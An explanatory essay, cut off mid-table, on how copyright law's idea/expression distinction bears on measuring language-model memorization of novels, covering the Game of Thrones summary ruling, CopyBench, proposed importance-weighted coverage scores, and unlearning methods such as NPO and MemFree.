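A chatbot could also give away the murder novel's ending without using any of its sentences. It could write a new scene in which the narrator confesses to the same killing, to the same person, after the same slip has exposed her. Extraction coverage of the 180-word confession would be zero, and the near-verbatim methods would find no match either.

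Tests that look only for matching words leave a serious gap for fiction, because the central part of a novel may be a plot turn or a character. In 1965 a federal court in New York described the essence of a story as its "plot, plan, arrangement, characters and dialogue", and only the dialogue depends on exact words. *CopyBench* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) cites that ruling to explain why it tests models for non-literal copying, which means reproducing plot, characters or structure in different words.

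### Where an idea becomes expression

Judge Learned Hand explained in 1930 why copyright covers more than wording. Otherwise, he wrote in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*, "a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". He also saw that anyone can describe a story at many levels, leaving out more of the incident each time, until the description is too general for one author to own. Here are four levels for the murder novel:

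1. Someone investigates a murder in a small town.
2. The narrator turns out to be the killer.
3. The narrator, who has moved in to comfort the victim's widow, confesses to her when the widow notices a page missing from the narrator's diary.
4. The 180 words of the confession.

Copyright protects the 180 words but not the idea of a killer who narrates, which Agatha Christie used in 1926. The widow and the diary fall in between. Copying one incident might not infringe, but the novelist's case is stronger if the copier also takes the events that lead up to it, in the same order. The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee argued in 1945 that copyright protects a work's "pattern", meaning the sequence of events and the way the characters affect one another.

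Hand ruled for the film studio in *Nichols* because the play and the film shared little more than a feud between a Jewish and an Irish family, a marriage between their children and a reconciliation. He thought nobody could ever draw a general boundary between idea and expression. If he was right, a numerical cut-off would be hard to justify.

### Thin and thick protection

Before American courts compare two works, they often filter out the material that copyright leaves free. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, list what the filter removes:

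- facts, including historical facts that took a researcher years to find;
- abstract ideas, such as the hero's journey;
- functional material, such as methods and procedures;
- stock scenes and themes that are customary in a genre, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*;
- names, titles and other very short phrases.

Stock scenes can be specific. In a 1942 case, the novelist James M. Cain complained that a film had copied his scene of a couple sheltering from a storm in a church. The judge held that details such as the prayer and the characters' hunger followed naturally from the situation.

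A work has "thicker" protection the more expression remains after filtering. A news article made up mostly of facts has thin protection, so only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A novel with developed characters has thick protection, and even a thorough rewording can infringe if it keeps the distinctive characters, relationships and narrative structure.

An exact-match score therefore suits some books better than others. It comes close to measuring what copyright protects in a memoir like Gerald Ford's, because *The Nation* was free to retell the events. For a novel, it measures only part of what copyright protects, which can also include the story.

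Copyright protection can also change with time. Haviv and colleagues say that it weakens when people adopt an element as a standard, and give the Java code that Google copied as an example. That example is debatable because the Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered the code and decided the case on fair use. Haviv and colleagues add that fame alone doesn't end protection. A fictional character can gain protection as its author develops it.

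### The *Game of Thrones* summary

On 27 October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan considered whether a summary of a novel could infringe copyright. A group of authors had sued OpenAI, partly over ChatGPT's summaries of their books and outlines for sequels, and OpenAI had asked him to dismiss the claim about outputs. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), OpenAI compared these outputs to the summaries of news articles in the *New York Times* case, which Stein had found were not substantially similar to the originals.

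Stein refused to dismiss the claim. He relied on two outputs based on George R. R. Martin's books, a summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel. According to The Epoch Times' *OpenAI Must Face Copyright Infringement* (2025), the summary covered the setting, the prologue, the main plot points and the ending. It had fewer than 580 words, about 0.2% of the novel's roughly 305,500, which is the same share that the confession takes up in the murder novel.

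IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) sets out his reasoning. He applied the "more discerning observer" test, which compares only the protected elements of a work. He counted setting, plot and characters as protected, but not stock characters, stock themes or abstract ideas. The summary left out many twists, but he thought it was an attempt to condense "some of the central copyrightable elements" of the novel. That is close to the idea of the heart of the work, though he was deciding whether the authors had a plausible infringement claim and had not yet considered fair use.

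He wrote that the news summaries were different because they restated facts and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. But a 580-word summary also differs from a long novel in length, and surely in sentence structure. The contrast between the two rulings therefore seems to rest mainly on copyright protecting fiction more strongly than news.

Stein held that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar, not that a jury would, and he took no position on fair use. He also did not rule on the other outputs, most of which he describes as "significantly less detailed" in a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI’s motion to dismiss claim* (2025). A shorter summary might therefore be safe, but the ruling doesn't establish how short it would have to be.

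Critics think he went too far. The law professor Matthew Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, called the ruling a "fundamental assault" on the distinction between ideas and expression in fiction. Sag compared the summary with the works in earlier cases, including a 128-page guide to the TV series *Twin Peaks* and a set of children's books based on famous novels. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* argued that copyright should not apply to a person who tells a friend what happened in a film.

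The critics' best point is the comparison with Wikipedia, whose plot summaries are often as detailed as this one. But Sag's reading, that short summaries of popular fiction are very likely infringing unless fair use protects them, goes further than anything Stein had to decide.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) also uses the Wikipedia comparison. It calls the summaries "short, high-level factual recitations" and argues that nobody who wanted to read Jonathan Franzen's 576-page *The Corrections* would settle for a summary. It adds that Martin's website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books.

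The word "factual" is doubtful here. In 1998 the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein, held that a *Seinfeld* trivia book had copied expression, because the show's writers had invented the "facts" it tested. The argument about lost sales is stronger, at least for Franzen, but less so for the murder novel, since some people who learn the ending will no longer want to read the book.

### Does a memorization test measure the wrong thing?

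Haviv and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that memorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. They say tests for memorization overstate the legal risk in some cases and understate it in others.

Measures of memorization overstate how much protected expression a model reproduces when the memorized material is generic, functional or factual, such as idioms, phone numbers, the plain mannequin that online shops use to display T-shirts, or the Getty Images watermark. They understate it when a model reproduces protected expression without repeating any training example. For example, an image generator can draw a recognizable Super Mario in a scene that, as far as the researchers know, was in none of its training images.

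The same two errors would occur with the murder novel:

| What the model outputs | Does copyright usually protect it? | Does an exact-match test count it? |
|---|---|---|
| The confession, word for word | Yes | Yes |
| The novel's copyright notice | No | Yes |
| A long proverb that a character quotes | No | Yes |
| The general idea of a killer who narrates | No | No |
| The widow, the diary and the events around them, retold in order | Quite possibly | No |

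Haviv and colleagues would have researchers ask four questions about any output:

- **Is it substantially similar to protected expression?** A copyright notice would fail here, however exactly the model reproduced it.
- **Is the similarity literal or non-literal?** For a work with thin protection, only literal or near-literal similarity counts.
- **Does the similarity persist across diverse prompts?** A model that gives the novel's ending to anyone who asks for a murder story poses a greater risk than one that needs half the scene as a prompt.
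- **Would similar outputs arise without access to the original work?** If they would, the novelist has little evidence of copying.

They also want researchers to report what they knew about a text before extracting it, such as whether they had the book in front of them. They accept that a study can be useful without meeting all of these standards.

Cooper and Grimmelmann disagree, arguing that memorization itself matters in law because the model is then a copy of the work even if no user ever sees the text. Haviv and colleagues reply that an encrypted PDF whose key nobody has holds all the information in the original, yet arguably isn't a copy. They also point to a case about a cable company's remote recording service, in which the court held that the subscribers who chose the programmes, not the company, made the copies.

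Much of this disagreement is about whether it matters how hard the text is to extract. The locked PDF might qualify under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which counts any method of extraction, but it would not under the effort test that Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply. The cable case helps a developer most when the user has typed in half the passage, and much less when the prompt is very short, as it was for *Harry Potter*.

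Neither side treats a low memorization score as proof that a retelling is safe, since Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition excludes retellings.

### Counting events and characters

CopyBench was an early attempt to measure non-literal copying automatically. Chen and colleagues built it around CliffsNotes, a series of study guides that summarize the plots of well-known books:

1. They chose 118 novels still in copyright and had GPT-4 list about 20 significant events from each guide's summary. They also listed the characters, nine per book on average.
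2. They gave the model under test the beginning of a story, based on one of the events, and asked it to write an original story.
3. A smaller language model checked which of the listed events appeared in the result. A text search looked for the characters' names, ignoring any that were already in the prompt.
4. They counted a story as copying if it passed a threshold of five events or three characters.

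In one example, Llama 3 70B wrote a story that shared three events and five characters with the first *Harry Potter* book. It counted as copying the characters but not the events. A separate test of literal copying gave the models 200 words from one of 16 novels and compared the output with the next 50 words. The table shows how often each model passed the thresholds:

| Model | Wording | Events | Character names |
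|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.4% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

These models date from 2024 or earlier. The test of wording used different books from the other two tests, so the columns aren't directly comparable, and the changes within each column are more informative. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, copying of wording fell by four-fifths while copying of events more than doubled.

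Safeguards designed for wording had a similar effect. Chen and colleagues tried a decoding method that rejects any token that would complete a run of words from a protected text. In Llama 3 70B, it cut literal copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, but event copying went from 6.9% to 7.2%. A developer who measured only wording could report a 94% improvement even though event copying had not fallen. Training models to follow instructions cut all three scores in Llama 3 70B, but in Mixtral, another open-weight model, event copying rose from 1.3% to 2.0%.

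The researchers also had people check a sample of the stories. The name search agreed well with these readers, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure that combines false alarms and misses. Event detection scored 0.76. Roughly a third of the events it reported were ones the readers didn't find, so a story with seven reported events might contain fewer than five real ones.

Accurate counts would still not settle the legal question, partly because the character test relies on names, which copyright generally doesn't protect by themselves. A model that renamed everyone in the murder novel but kept their histories and relationships would get a character score of zero. The event test uses events from a study guide, which roughly selects for importance, but then counts them all equally. A model that reproduced the narrator's exposure and confession and invented everything else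 would match one or two events out of 20, well under the threshold.

Chen and colleagues did not report results for novels published after the models were trained, which would have shown how often stories overlap by chance. The 0.2% event score for Llama 2 7B suggests that chance overlap is rare, although a larger model may be better at predicting what usually happens in a genre. Chen and colleagues also warn against drawing legal conclusions from the results.

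### Using a language model as the judge

Later methods try to grade similarity instead of counting matches. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes an earlier system, AIStorySimilarity, which compares stories on plot, character and theme. Its scores correlated with human ratings of plot and character at 0.72 to 0.85, which means the scores account for between about half and a little under three-quarters of the variation in those ratings. The paper's own framework, PSALM, follows EU law and has a language model grade style and narrative voice as well as plot.

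The evidence that such judges agree with people comes mostly from other tasks. In studies that Scharrenberg and Sun cite, GPT-4 agreed with human annotators more than 80% of the time when rating answers to questions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.74 when looking for flaws in legal arguments. Neither task involves deciding whether one novel takes too much from another. Scharrenberg and Sun say legal experts still need to check how automated scores relate to findings of infringement.

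Agreement with ordinary readers would also be an incomplete test. Readers may rate two murder mysteries as very similar because both have a country house, a storm and a suspicious butler, which are stock elements that a court would filter out. Human or machine raters would need instructions to ignore such elements and a way to identify them.

### Estimating how original an element is

Some researchers want to use language models and image generators for that job too. Haviv and colleagues define an element as generic if it appears often across many works. A model trained on an enormous collection roughly represents that collection, so an element it produces readily, without any hint of a particular source, may be generic. Most of the work they cite applies this idea to images.

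Famous elements and generic ones can look alike. An image generator asked for a video-game plumber may produce Super Mario repeatedly. This could mean that the element is a cliché or that the model has learned one company's character very well. Haviv and colleagues use persistence across prompts as a sign of copying, but elsewhere treat a model's reliance on memorized material as a sign that the material is generic. Either reading can be right, but a frequency score alone can't show which one applies.

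A comparison with a model that has never seen the work would help. Suppose a researcher asks a model trained before the murder novel came out for 1,000 murder stories. The narrator is the killer in 60 of them, which suggests that the twist isn't specific to this novel. None includes a confession prompted by a missing diary page, so the model's true rate of producing one is probably below 0.3%. If a newer model given the same prompts includes that confession in 40 stories, chance is unlikely to explain it, although the model may have learned the plot from reviews.

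The result also depends on how the researcher describes the element. "The killer confesses" would match a large share of the older model's stories, while "the killer confesses to the widow over a missing diary page" might match none. Hand described this problem in 1930. The researcher has to choose the level of description, preferably before seeing the output, and explain why the element at that level belongs to the author.

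## Could a score give more weight to central passages?

Extraction coverage, the share of a book's characters that a model can reproduce, gives words in the murder novel's confession the same weight as words in a dinner order. One remedy is to weight each passage by its importance, but as of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a memorization score that does this.

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), which studies how training decisions affect memorization, notes that only expressive elements matter for copyright, but its measures count all text equally. It therefore treats its results as upper bounds. This is reasonable for the total amount of expression a model has memorized, but it doesn't show whether that total includes the central passages.

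The nearest published idea applies to training rather than scoring. TF-IDF is an old formula that rates a word highly if it is common in one document and rare in others. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) uses it to give such words more weight in training. In five models, this shortened the longest memorized strings and added less than 3% to the computation. But rarity is an unreliable sign of importance. A confession such as "I did not leave him alive" can be central to a story without containing any rare words.

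### How a weighted score would work

Here is an invented score, for illustration only:

1. Divide the book into *n* passages.
2. Give each passage *i* a weight *w_i* for its importance, so that all the weights add up to 1.
3. Test the model on each passage and record *r_i*, the share of the passage that it reproduces, from 0 to 1.

$$\text{weighted coverage} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i$$

If each passage's weight is its share of the book's length, the formula gives ordinary coverage. Ordinary coverage is therefore already a weighted score, in which a passage's importance is proportional to its length.

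Suppose an expert divides the 90,000-word murder novel into 500 passages of 180 words and assigns these weights:

| Passages | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The confession | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| The scenes that lead directly to it | 4 | 2.5% | 10% |
| Other important passages | 41 | 0.6% | 24.6% |
| Ordinary passages | 454 | 0.1% | 45.4% |

Model A reproduces five ordinary passages. Model B reproduces the confession and the four scenes that lead to it. Each reproduces 900 words, so both have ordinary coverage of 1%. Weighted coverage is 0.5% for model A (5 × 0.1%) and 30% for model B (20% + 4 × 2.5%). A third model that reproduced everything except the confession would have ordinary coverage of 99.8% and weighted coverage of 80%.

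Weights also make mistakes in step 3 more serious. In the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments, as Cooper explains, a five-word match counted everywhere those words occurred in the book, even if the model had produced them only once. If one of those places were in the confession, five stock words there would add about 0.56% to the weighted score, more than model A gets for 900 words of genuine copying. A weighted score would therefore need a strict test of memorization for each passage, calibrated on text the model has never seen.

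### Where the weights could come from

Literary scholars show which passages they consider important by quoting them. Arnold and Jäschke, in *Lotte and Annette*, measured this using scholarly articles on two German novellas, 44 on *Die Judenbuche* and 49 on *Michael Kohlhaas*. Their program finds every run of at least five words that an article shares with the novella, allowing for omissions and small misquotations, then counts how often scholars have quoted each stretch of the text. It recovered about 90% of the marked quotations. Between 70% and 82% of what it flagged was counted as correct, but the true figure is probably higher because some articles quote without quotation marks.

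These counts could serve as weights almost directly, but few books have enough scholarship, and a novel published last year may have no scholarly articles about it. *Is Expert Knowledge Key?*, from Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, describes the project's website, which covers 12 German works, all long out of copyright. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) uses excerpts of literary analysis that each quote one to five sentences. The excerpts cover a wider range of books, but those books are also in the public domain.

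Critics also don't necessarily quote the passages that matter most to the plot. *A combined approach to the relevance of text passages* compares critics' quotations from *Die Judenbuche* with a plot score, which gives each verb phrase up to seven points depending on how much it changes the situation. Critics quoted the beginning and the end most. Passages with high plot scores mattered for following the story, while those with low scores more often contained dialogue or narrator's comments that already suggested an interpretation. The study covers only one novella, and the researchers want to test the pattern on more. If it holds, critics might quote the murder novel's remark about marriage more often than the confession.

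Researchers who count quotations are cautious about interpreting the counts. Arnold and Fiechter (2022) argue in *Lesen, was wirklich wichtig ist* that a passage is important only in relation to some context, such as a theme or an author's whole output. They also ask to what extent scholars quote certain passages just to show that they know the earlier literature. The choice of quotation can be fairly arbitrary too. Human raters for *RELIC* (2022), a dataset of literary claims and the quotations that support them, found that several quotations sometimes supported the same claim equally well.

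Study guides are a better source for plot. Wilmot and Keller (2021) used chapter summaries from the study-guide site Shmoop to label which events matter in classic novels, much as CopyBench took its events from CliffsNotes. In both cases, a summary can show which events are important but not which sentences express them best.

Ordinary readers have marked far more texts than scholars have. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied 2,523 sets of highlights on 120 web pages. Both work for Glasp, which runs a highlighting service. They compared the same number of sentences from each reader, 14 out of 70 on a typical page. Two readers had about 4.1 sentences in common, but the tendency to mark early and long sentences would alone produce about 3.5. Shared judgement about the content therefore accounted for roughly half a sentence of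 this overlap.

The combined marks of many readers are more predictable than one person's, but they are still skewed toward the start of the page. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) found that marks lie on average 41% of the way through a page. All these figures come from web pages. Readers of a murder mystery may agree much more about its turning point, especially if they are asked to name it, but the highlighting studies can't show whether they do.

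Quotation sites and web searches measure fame. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues had trouble using search-engine counts to identify memorable film lines. Searching for the line alone also finds people who use the same words without thinking of the film. Adding the film's title excludes many real quotations, because people rarely name the source of a line that everyone knows.

Publishers' licences are the source closest to the evidence in the Ford case, where *Time* had agreed to pay for an excerpt. They record what somebody was willing to pay before any dispute arose. However, a licence sets one price for thousands of words, so it doesn't rank the sentences. The murder novel's publisher also has good reason to refuse to license the confession at any price.

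Language models could cheaply rate every passage of any book, and they can predict to some extent which passages readers highlight. In *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), GPT-5.4 selected 38.4% of the sentences that many readers had marked and 19.9% of comparable unmarked sentences. It predicted the crowd's highlights about as well as one additional reader. A word-counting method from 1958 did nearly half as well.

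Models may agree with each other too readily. In the study of 120 web pages, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had about 8.7 of 14 sentences in common, twice as many as two readers did. If five models all chose the same passage, much of their agreement could come from shared habits rather than the passage's importance. None of the 18 models tested agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with each other. A model might also rate a passage as important because it has memorized it, which would bias the score.

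Model judges have similar trouble with legal categories. Scharrenberg and Sun found that their system for grading similarity between texts was more reliable at the extremes than in borderline cases, though they tested it on examples they wrote themselves rather than real disputes. Rating importance is a different task, but borderline passages would probably be hard to rate too.

### What could go wrong

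Small disagreements about the weights can change the score a great deal. If a second expert gave the confession 5% and moved the other 15 points to passages that model B had not reproduced, model B's score for the same output would fall from 30% to 15%. The same expert may also choose different weights at different times. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite an older study in which people who chose the most important sentences in a text made different choices when they repeated the task later.

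Anyone using such a score should therefore measure agreement first and correct it for chance. Nakayashiki and Watanabe have two raters, *A* and *B*, each choose *b* sentences, and calculate

$$\text{excess agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B| - \text{overlap expected by chance}}{b}$$

The overlap expected by chance comes from replacing each chosen sentence with a random one of similar length and position. The sentences two readers chose overlapped by 29.2%, against 25.2% by chance, an excess of 4 percentage points. The excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 was about 20 points.

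Raters may also do better if they compare passages in pairs. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found it easier to choose the more memorable of two film lines than to decide whether one line was memorable. In their small pilot, six people chose correctly 78% of the time on average, though individual scores ranged from 58% to 100%. If raters of the murder novel agreed about the confession but not about the 41 other important passages, reporting that would be better than averaging their ratings, which would hide the disagreement.

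Weights based on quotation are also circular, because the lines that people quote most have the most copies in the training data. A score that favors these lines will tend to suggest that models memorize the heart of a book, even if they don't memorize its other central passages. A test of whether a model outputs a particular famous line is still valid, but the circularity is a serious problem for any claim that models memorize central passages *because* they are central. Weights for testing that claim should come from people who judge the text itself, ideally before the public has had time to quote it.

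A fixed weight for each passage also ignores the purpose of the copying, which was important in the *Campbell* parody case. Researchers could reduce this problem by rating each passage separately for plot, expression, recognizability and commercial value, and giving no weight to facts or other material that copyright doesn't protect. A lawyer could then choose the rating relevant to the case, but ratings made in advance can't account for how the copied passage is used.

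The most serious objection is that a weighted score can make a legal judgement look like a measurement. A developer's expert could weight passages by length, giving model B a score of 1%, while the novelist's expert could give the confession 90% of the weight, raising the score above 90%. Both experts would be using the same formula and the same outputs. Computer scientists run into this difficulty with other legal concepts. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), which proposes a mathematical definition of copyright protection for generative models, suggests that a precise definition of substantial similarity may be impossible. It instead uses a function that can be read as the opinion of a typical judge or jury. A proof can use this function without calculating its value, but a score needs an actual number.

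Choosing a memorization test also requires judgement. When Wei and colleagues inserted Wikipedia passages into training data, they could detect memorization after four copies by measuring how predictable the text had become, but only after 16 by testing whether the model continued it exactly. They concluded that numerical measures were unlikely to be useful on their own in copyright debates.

For these reasons, a researcher should fix the labels before running the model and report a profile instead of a single score. For the two models above, it might begin like this:

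| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Words reproduced | 900 | 900 |
| Ordinary coverage | 1% | 1% |
| Confession | Not reproduced | All 180 words |
| Scenes that lead to it | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Other important passages | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Ordinary passages | 5 of 454 | 0 of 454 |

The researcher would add to the table the extraction probability of each passage, who chose the labels and when, and how well the raters agreed. The table contains no weights, and someone who disagrees with a label can move that passage to another row without redoing the test. A weighted score could still help a person decide which books to examine first when there are many.

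### Testing whether models memorize central passages more

A weighted score would be most useful if models treat central passages differently from ordinary ones. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could do so with methods that already exist:

1. Choose books that few people quote, and have several raters mark the central passages without seeing any model output.
2. Pair each central passage with an ordinary one from the same book that has the same length and a similar position.
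3. Check that a model that has never seen the book finds both passages about equally predictable. This matters because memorable film lines use rarer words than ordinary ones, so central passages may be harder to guess.
4. Measure how much more probable each passage becomes in a model trained on it.

If *p* is the probability that a trained model gives passage *x*, and *p₀* is the probability from an otherwise similar model that never saw it, the gain from training is

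$$s(x) = \log_{10} p(x) - \log_{10} p_0(x)$$

The result of the experiment is the average difference in gain between each central passage *c_i* and its ordinary partner *o_i*:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[s(c_i) - s(o_i)\bigr]$$

Suppose both passages in a pair start with a probability of 10⁻³⁰. Training raises the central one to 10⁻¹² and the ordinary one to 10⁻²⁰, so they gain 18 and 10 orders of magnitude, and the pair contributes 8 to the average. A difference of 8 means the central passage became 100 million times more probable relative to the ordinary one.

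Wei and colleagues' Hubble project already provides most of what this needs, because it inserted passages a controlled number of times and trained a twin of each model without them. A new version could insert both members of each pair the same number of times. If *D* were still clearly above zero, something about the writing itself would make central passages easier to memorize. If central passages had an advantage only in models trained on ordinary web data, extra copies would be the likely explanation. If they had no advantage in either case, ordinary coverage would be a fair guide, on average, to how much of the heart a model had memorized.

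Hubble's models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results might not carry over to the largest commercial models. Existing models such as Llama 3.1 70B have no matching version trained without the book. Researchers could instead use Cooper and colleagues' margin, the number of factors of ten by which a passage's probability exceeds the highest for comparable unseen text. Requiring a margin of five reduces the share of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorized from 68.5% to 55.6%. Comparing the margins of central and ordinary passages would show whether the evidence of memorization is stronger for the central ones, but not whether extra copies in the training data were the reason.

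Poor matching could produce a false result. Nakayashiki and Watanabe simulated data with no real effect, and a method that controlled only for position still detected an effect in 20–36% of runs, against an intended 2.5%. Matching on both position and length reduced the rate to 4.5–7%. Researchers could run a similar check by randomly choosing passages with the same lengths and positions as the central ones, labelling them as central, and confirming that *D* is close to zero.

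Careful matching can also exclude many passages. Nakayashiki and Watanabe had to discard 37.9% of the marked sentences because no unmarked sentence on the same page was similar enough. The most distinctive passages in a novel, such as the only confession in the murder novel, may be the hardest to match. The experiment could show how models treat central passages in general, but someone would still have to test the confession's 180 words to find out whether a model has memorized them.

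## Does unlearning remove the heart of a work or only its wording?

If the murder novel's author shows a developer that its model outputs the 180-word confession, the developer could add an output filter that blocks the text, or use unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the novel. Unlearning is good at stopping a model from reciting text but seems less good at stopping it from retelling a story, although the evidence on retelling comes mainly from one small study. Nobody appears to have measured its effect on central passages in particular.

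### How unlearning works

The surest way to make a model unlearn a novel is to train a new model on the same data without the novel, but few developers can afford that. Llama 2 7B, one of Meta's smaller models, took more than 184,000 GPU hours to train. Researchers therefore adjust the existing model to try to approximate what retraining would have produced. They use a forget set, which here would be the novel, and often a retain set of text that the model should still handle well.

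Gradient ascent, the simplest technique, reverses training so that the actual next token becomes less probable. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) points out that if the book contains the words "Hello. My name is Harry", penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" mainly damages its understanding of the phrase "my name is". Gradient ascent also keeps changing the model after it has forgotten the text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained this way soon lost unrelated abilities and produced gibberish.

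Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), pushes less hard as the model forgets. Let *r* be the probability the model now gives a passage, divided by the probability the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

over the forget set, where β is a setting the researcher chooses. In practice, it works like this:

1. Keep a copy of the original model for comparison.
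2. Lower the probability of each passage in the forget set, multiplying the gradient ascent push by *W* = 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β).
3. Usually, train on the retain set at the same time, to protect the model's other abilities.

At the start *r* is 1, so *W* is 1 and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. Once a passage is a hundred times less probable than before, *W* falls to about 0.02 if β is 1, but only to 0.77 if β is 0.1. Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on biographies of fictitious authors. When they tried to remove 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a retain set came close to matching a retrained model while keeping most of the model's other abilities.

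NPO has no term for importance, so the confession counts the same as any other passage of equal length. NPO also pushes a passage down less as its probability falls further from its starting point, and a strongly memorized passage starts high. If the model had a 90% chance of reproducing a famous line, a hundredfold drop would leave 0.9%, which is still nine times the threshold in the 200-book study. Further training may lower that probability, but only weakly with β at 1. NPO lowers the probability of the novel's exact words, and the forget set doesn't include a paraphrase of the confession.

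### Filters compared with changes to the weights

MemFree, a filter of the kind that Chen and colleagues tested, rejects any token that would complete a run of words on a blocklist. A developer can also instruct the model to act ignorant. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) gives an example in which Llama 2, asked about the time-travel device in the *Harry Potter* books, replies that it has never heard of such a thing. The answer counts as successful unlearning, though the model's weights are unchanged.

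*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods using a benchmark called CoTaEval. In one experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on news articles until it had memorized them, then tried to stop it from reproducing them. The first column below shows how often a method's output was less similar to the article than the output of another method picked at random. The other two columns show how well the model answered factual questions, on a scale of 0 to 100.

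| Method | Beat another method on similarity | Facts from the blocked articles | Facts from other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Instruction not to infringe | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| MemFree filter | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 |
| Unlearning by preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 |

The preference method in the last row is related to NPO, which the team did not test. It reduced similarity the most, but the model lost about 30% of its score on the blocked articles and nearly 40% on articles that nobody had asked to remove. MemFree kept most of the facts but often let near-copies through, because a misspelling or an extra space was enough to break an exact match.

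Filtering and unlearning also fail in different cases. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, but the changes made by unlearning are in the weights they download. Unlearning has no effect on text that a chatbot finds through web search and copies into its answer, but a filter can catch that text too.

### What should the model forget?

Researchers have disagreed about what successful unlearning would look like. Eldan and Russinovich wanted Llama 2 7B to forget the world of *Harry Potter* as well as the text. They had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive names and phrases with bland substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They also trained a second copy of the model on the books to see which predictions became stronger. They used the substitutes and the second copy to estimate what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict at each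 point, then trained the original model to make those predictions.

The unlearning took about one hour of computing. Afterward, the model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball". Its score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books dropped from 0.290 to 0.007, and the remaining leaks were at about the level of a Wikipedia article.

This method breaks the links between characters, places and events, so it affects more of the story than NPO does. But Eldan and Russinovich suspect that it worked partly because the books are full of unusual names. The murder novel's confession involves a widow, a diary and a missing page, which appear in many other books, so a list of distinctive terms might miss all three.

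The method also removed knowledge the model should have kept. According to *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the altered model answered that there was no book series called "Harry Potter" and named Chris Moriarty as the author of one of the novels. Eldan and Russinovich had warned that the model might also forget articles about the books, and suggested training it on those articles again.

The two main benchmarks from 2024 treat knowledge of a book in opposite ways. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts it as a failure if the model can still answer questions about the forgotten text, such as what Aunt Petunia tells her son, although the model should keep what the *Harry Potter* fan wiki contains. *CoTaEval* (Wei and colleagues, 2024), which cites the Supreme Court's ruling on the Ford memoir, counts it as a failure if the facts disappear. *CoTaEval* is closer to copyright law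 for news, but neither benchmark is quite right for fiction, because a detailed set of invented "facts" may be protected.

MUSE tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters. NPO was among the best at removing both the wording and the knowledge, but it sharply reduced the model's usefulness on the retain set. The problems grew when the methods had to remove more text or handle several requests in a row, as they would if many authors asked a developer to remove their work.

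MUSE reports average overlap across the forget set, which could hide the survival of a central passage. If 499 of the murder novel's 500 passages scored 0.10 after unlearning and the confession scored 1.00, the average would be 0.102.

### The PSALM study

In a June 2026 study, Scharrenberg and Sun used their PSALM framework to test whether unlearning also removes style and story. They started with about 500 out-of-copyright passages by eleven Dutch authors, all written before 1900, and had AI models translate them into modern Dutch and English. They paired each passage with a request for a scene like it and trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, until it recited the passages almost perfectly. They then used NPO to make it forget about 130 of them.

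A language model, GPT-5-nano, then compared the output with the original passage. It applied ten tests that the researchers derived from EU copyright law and literary theory:

- **Similarity:** writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, sequence of scenes, and world-building.
- **Possible defences:** parody, pastiche, quotation, and stock scenes (*scènes à faire*).

Each test consists of smaller questions. For plot, GPT-5-nano assesses features such as the order of events, overall structure, conflicts and turning points, using weights the researchers chose. It then picks one of five scores from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). Three standard measures of word overlap serve as a comparison.

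| | Before any training on the passages | After training | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
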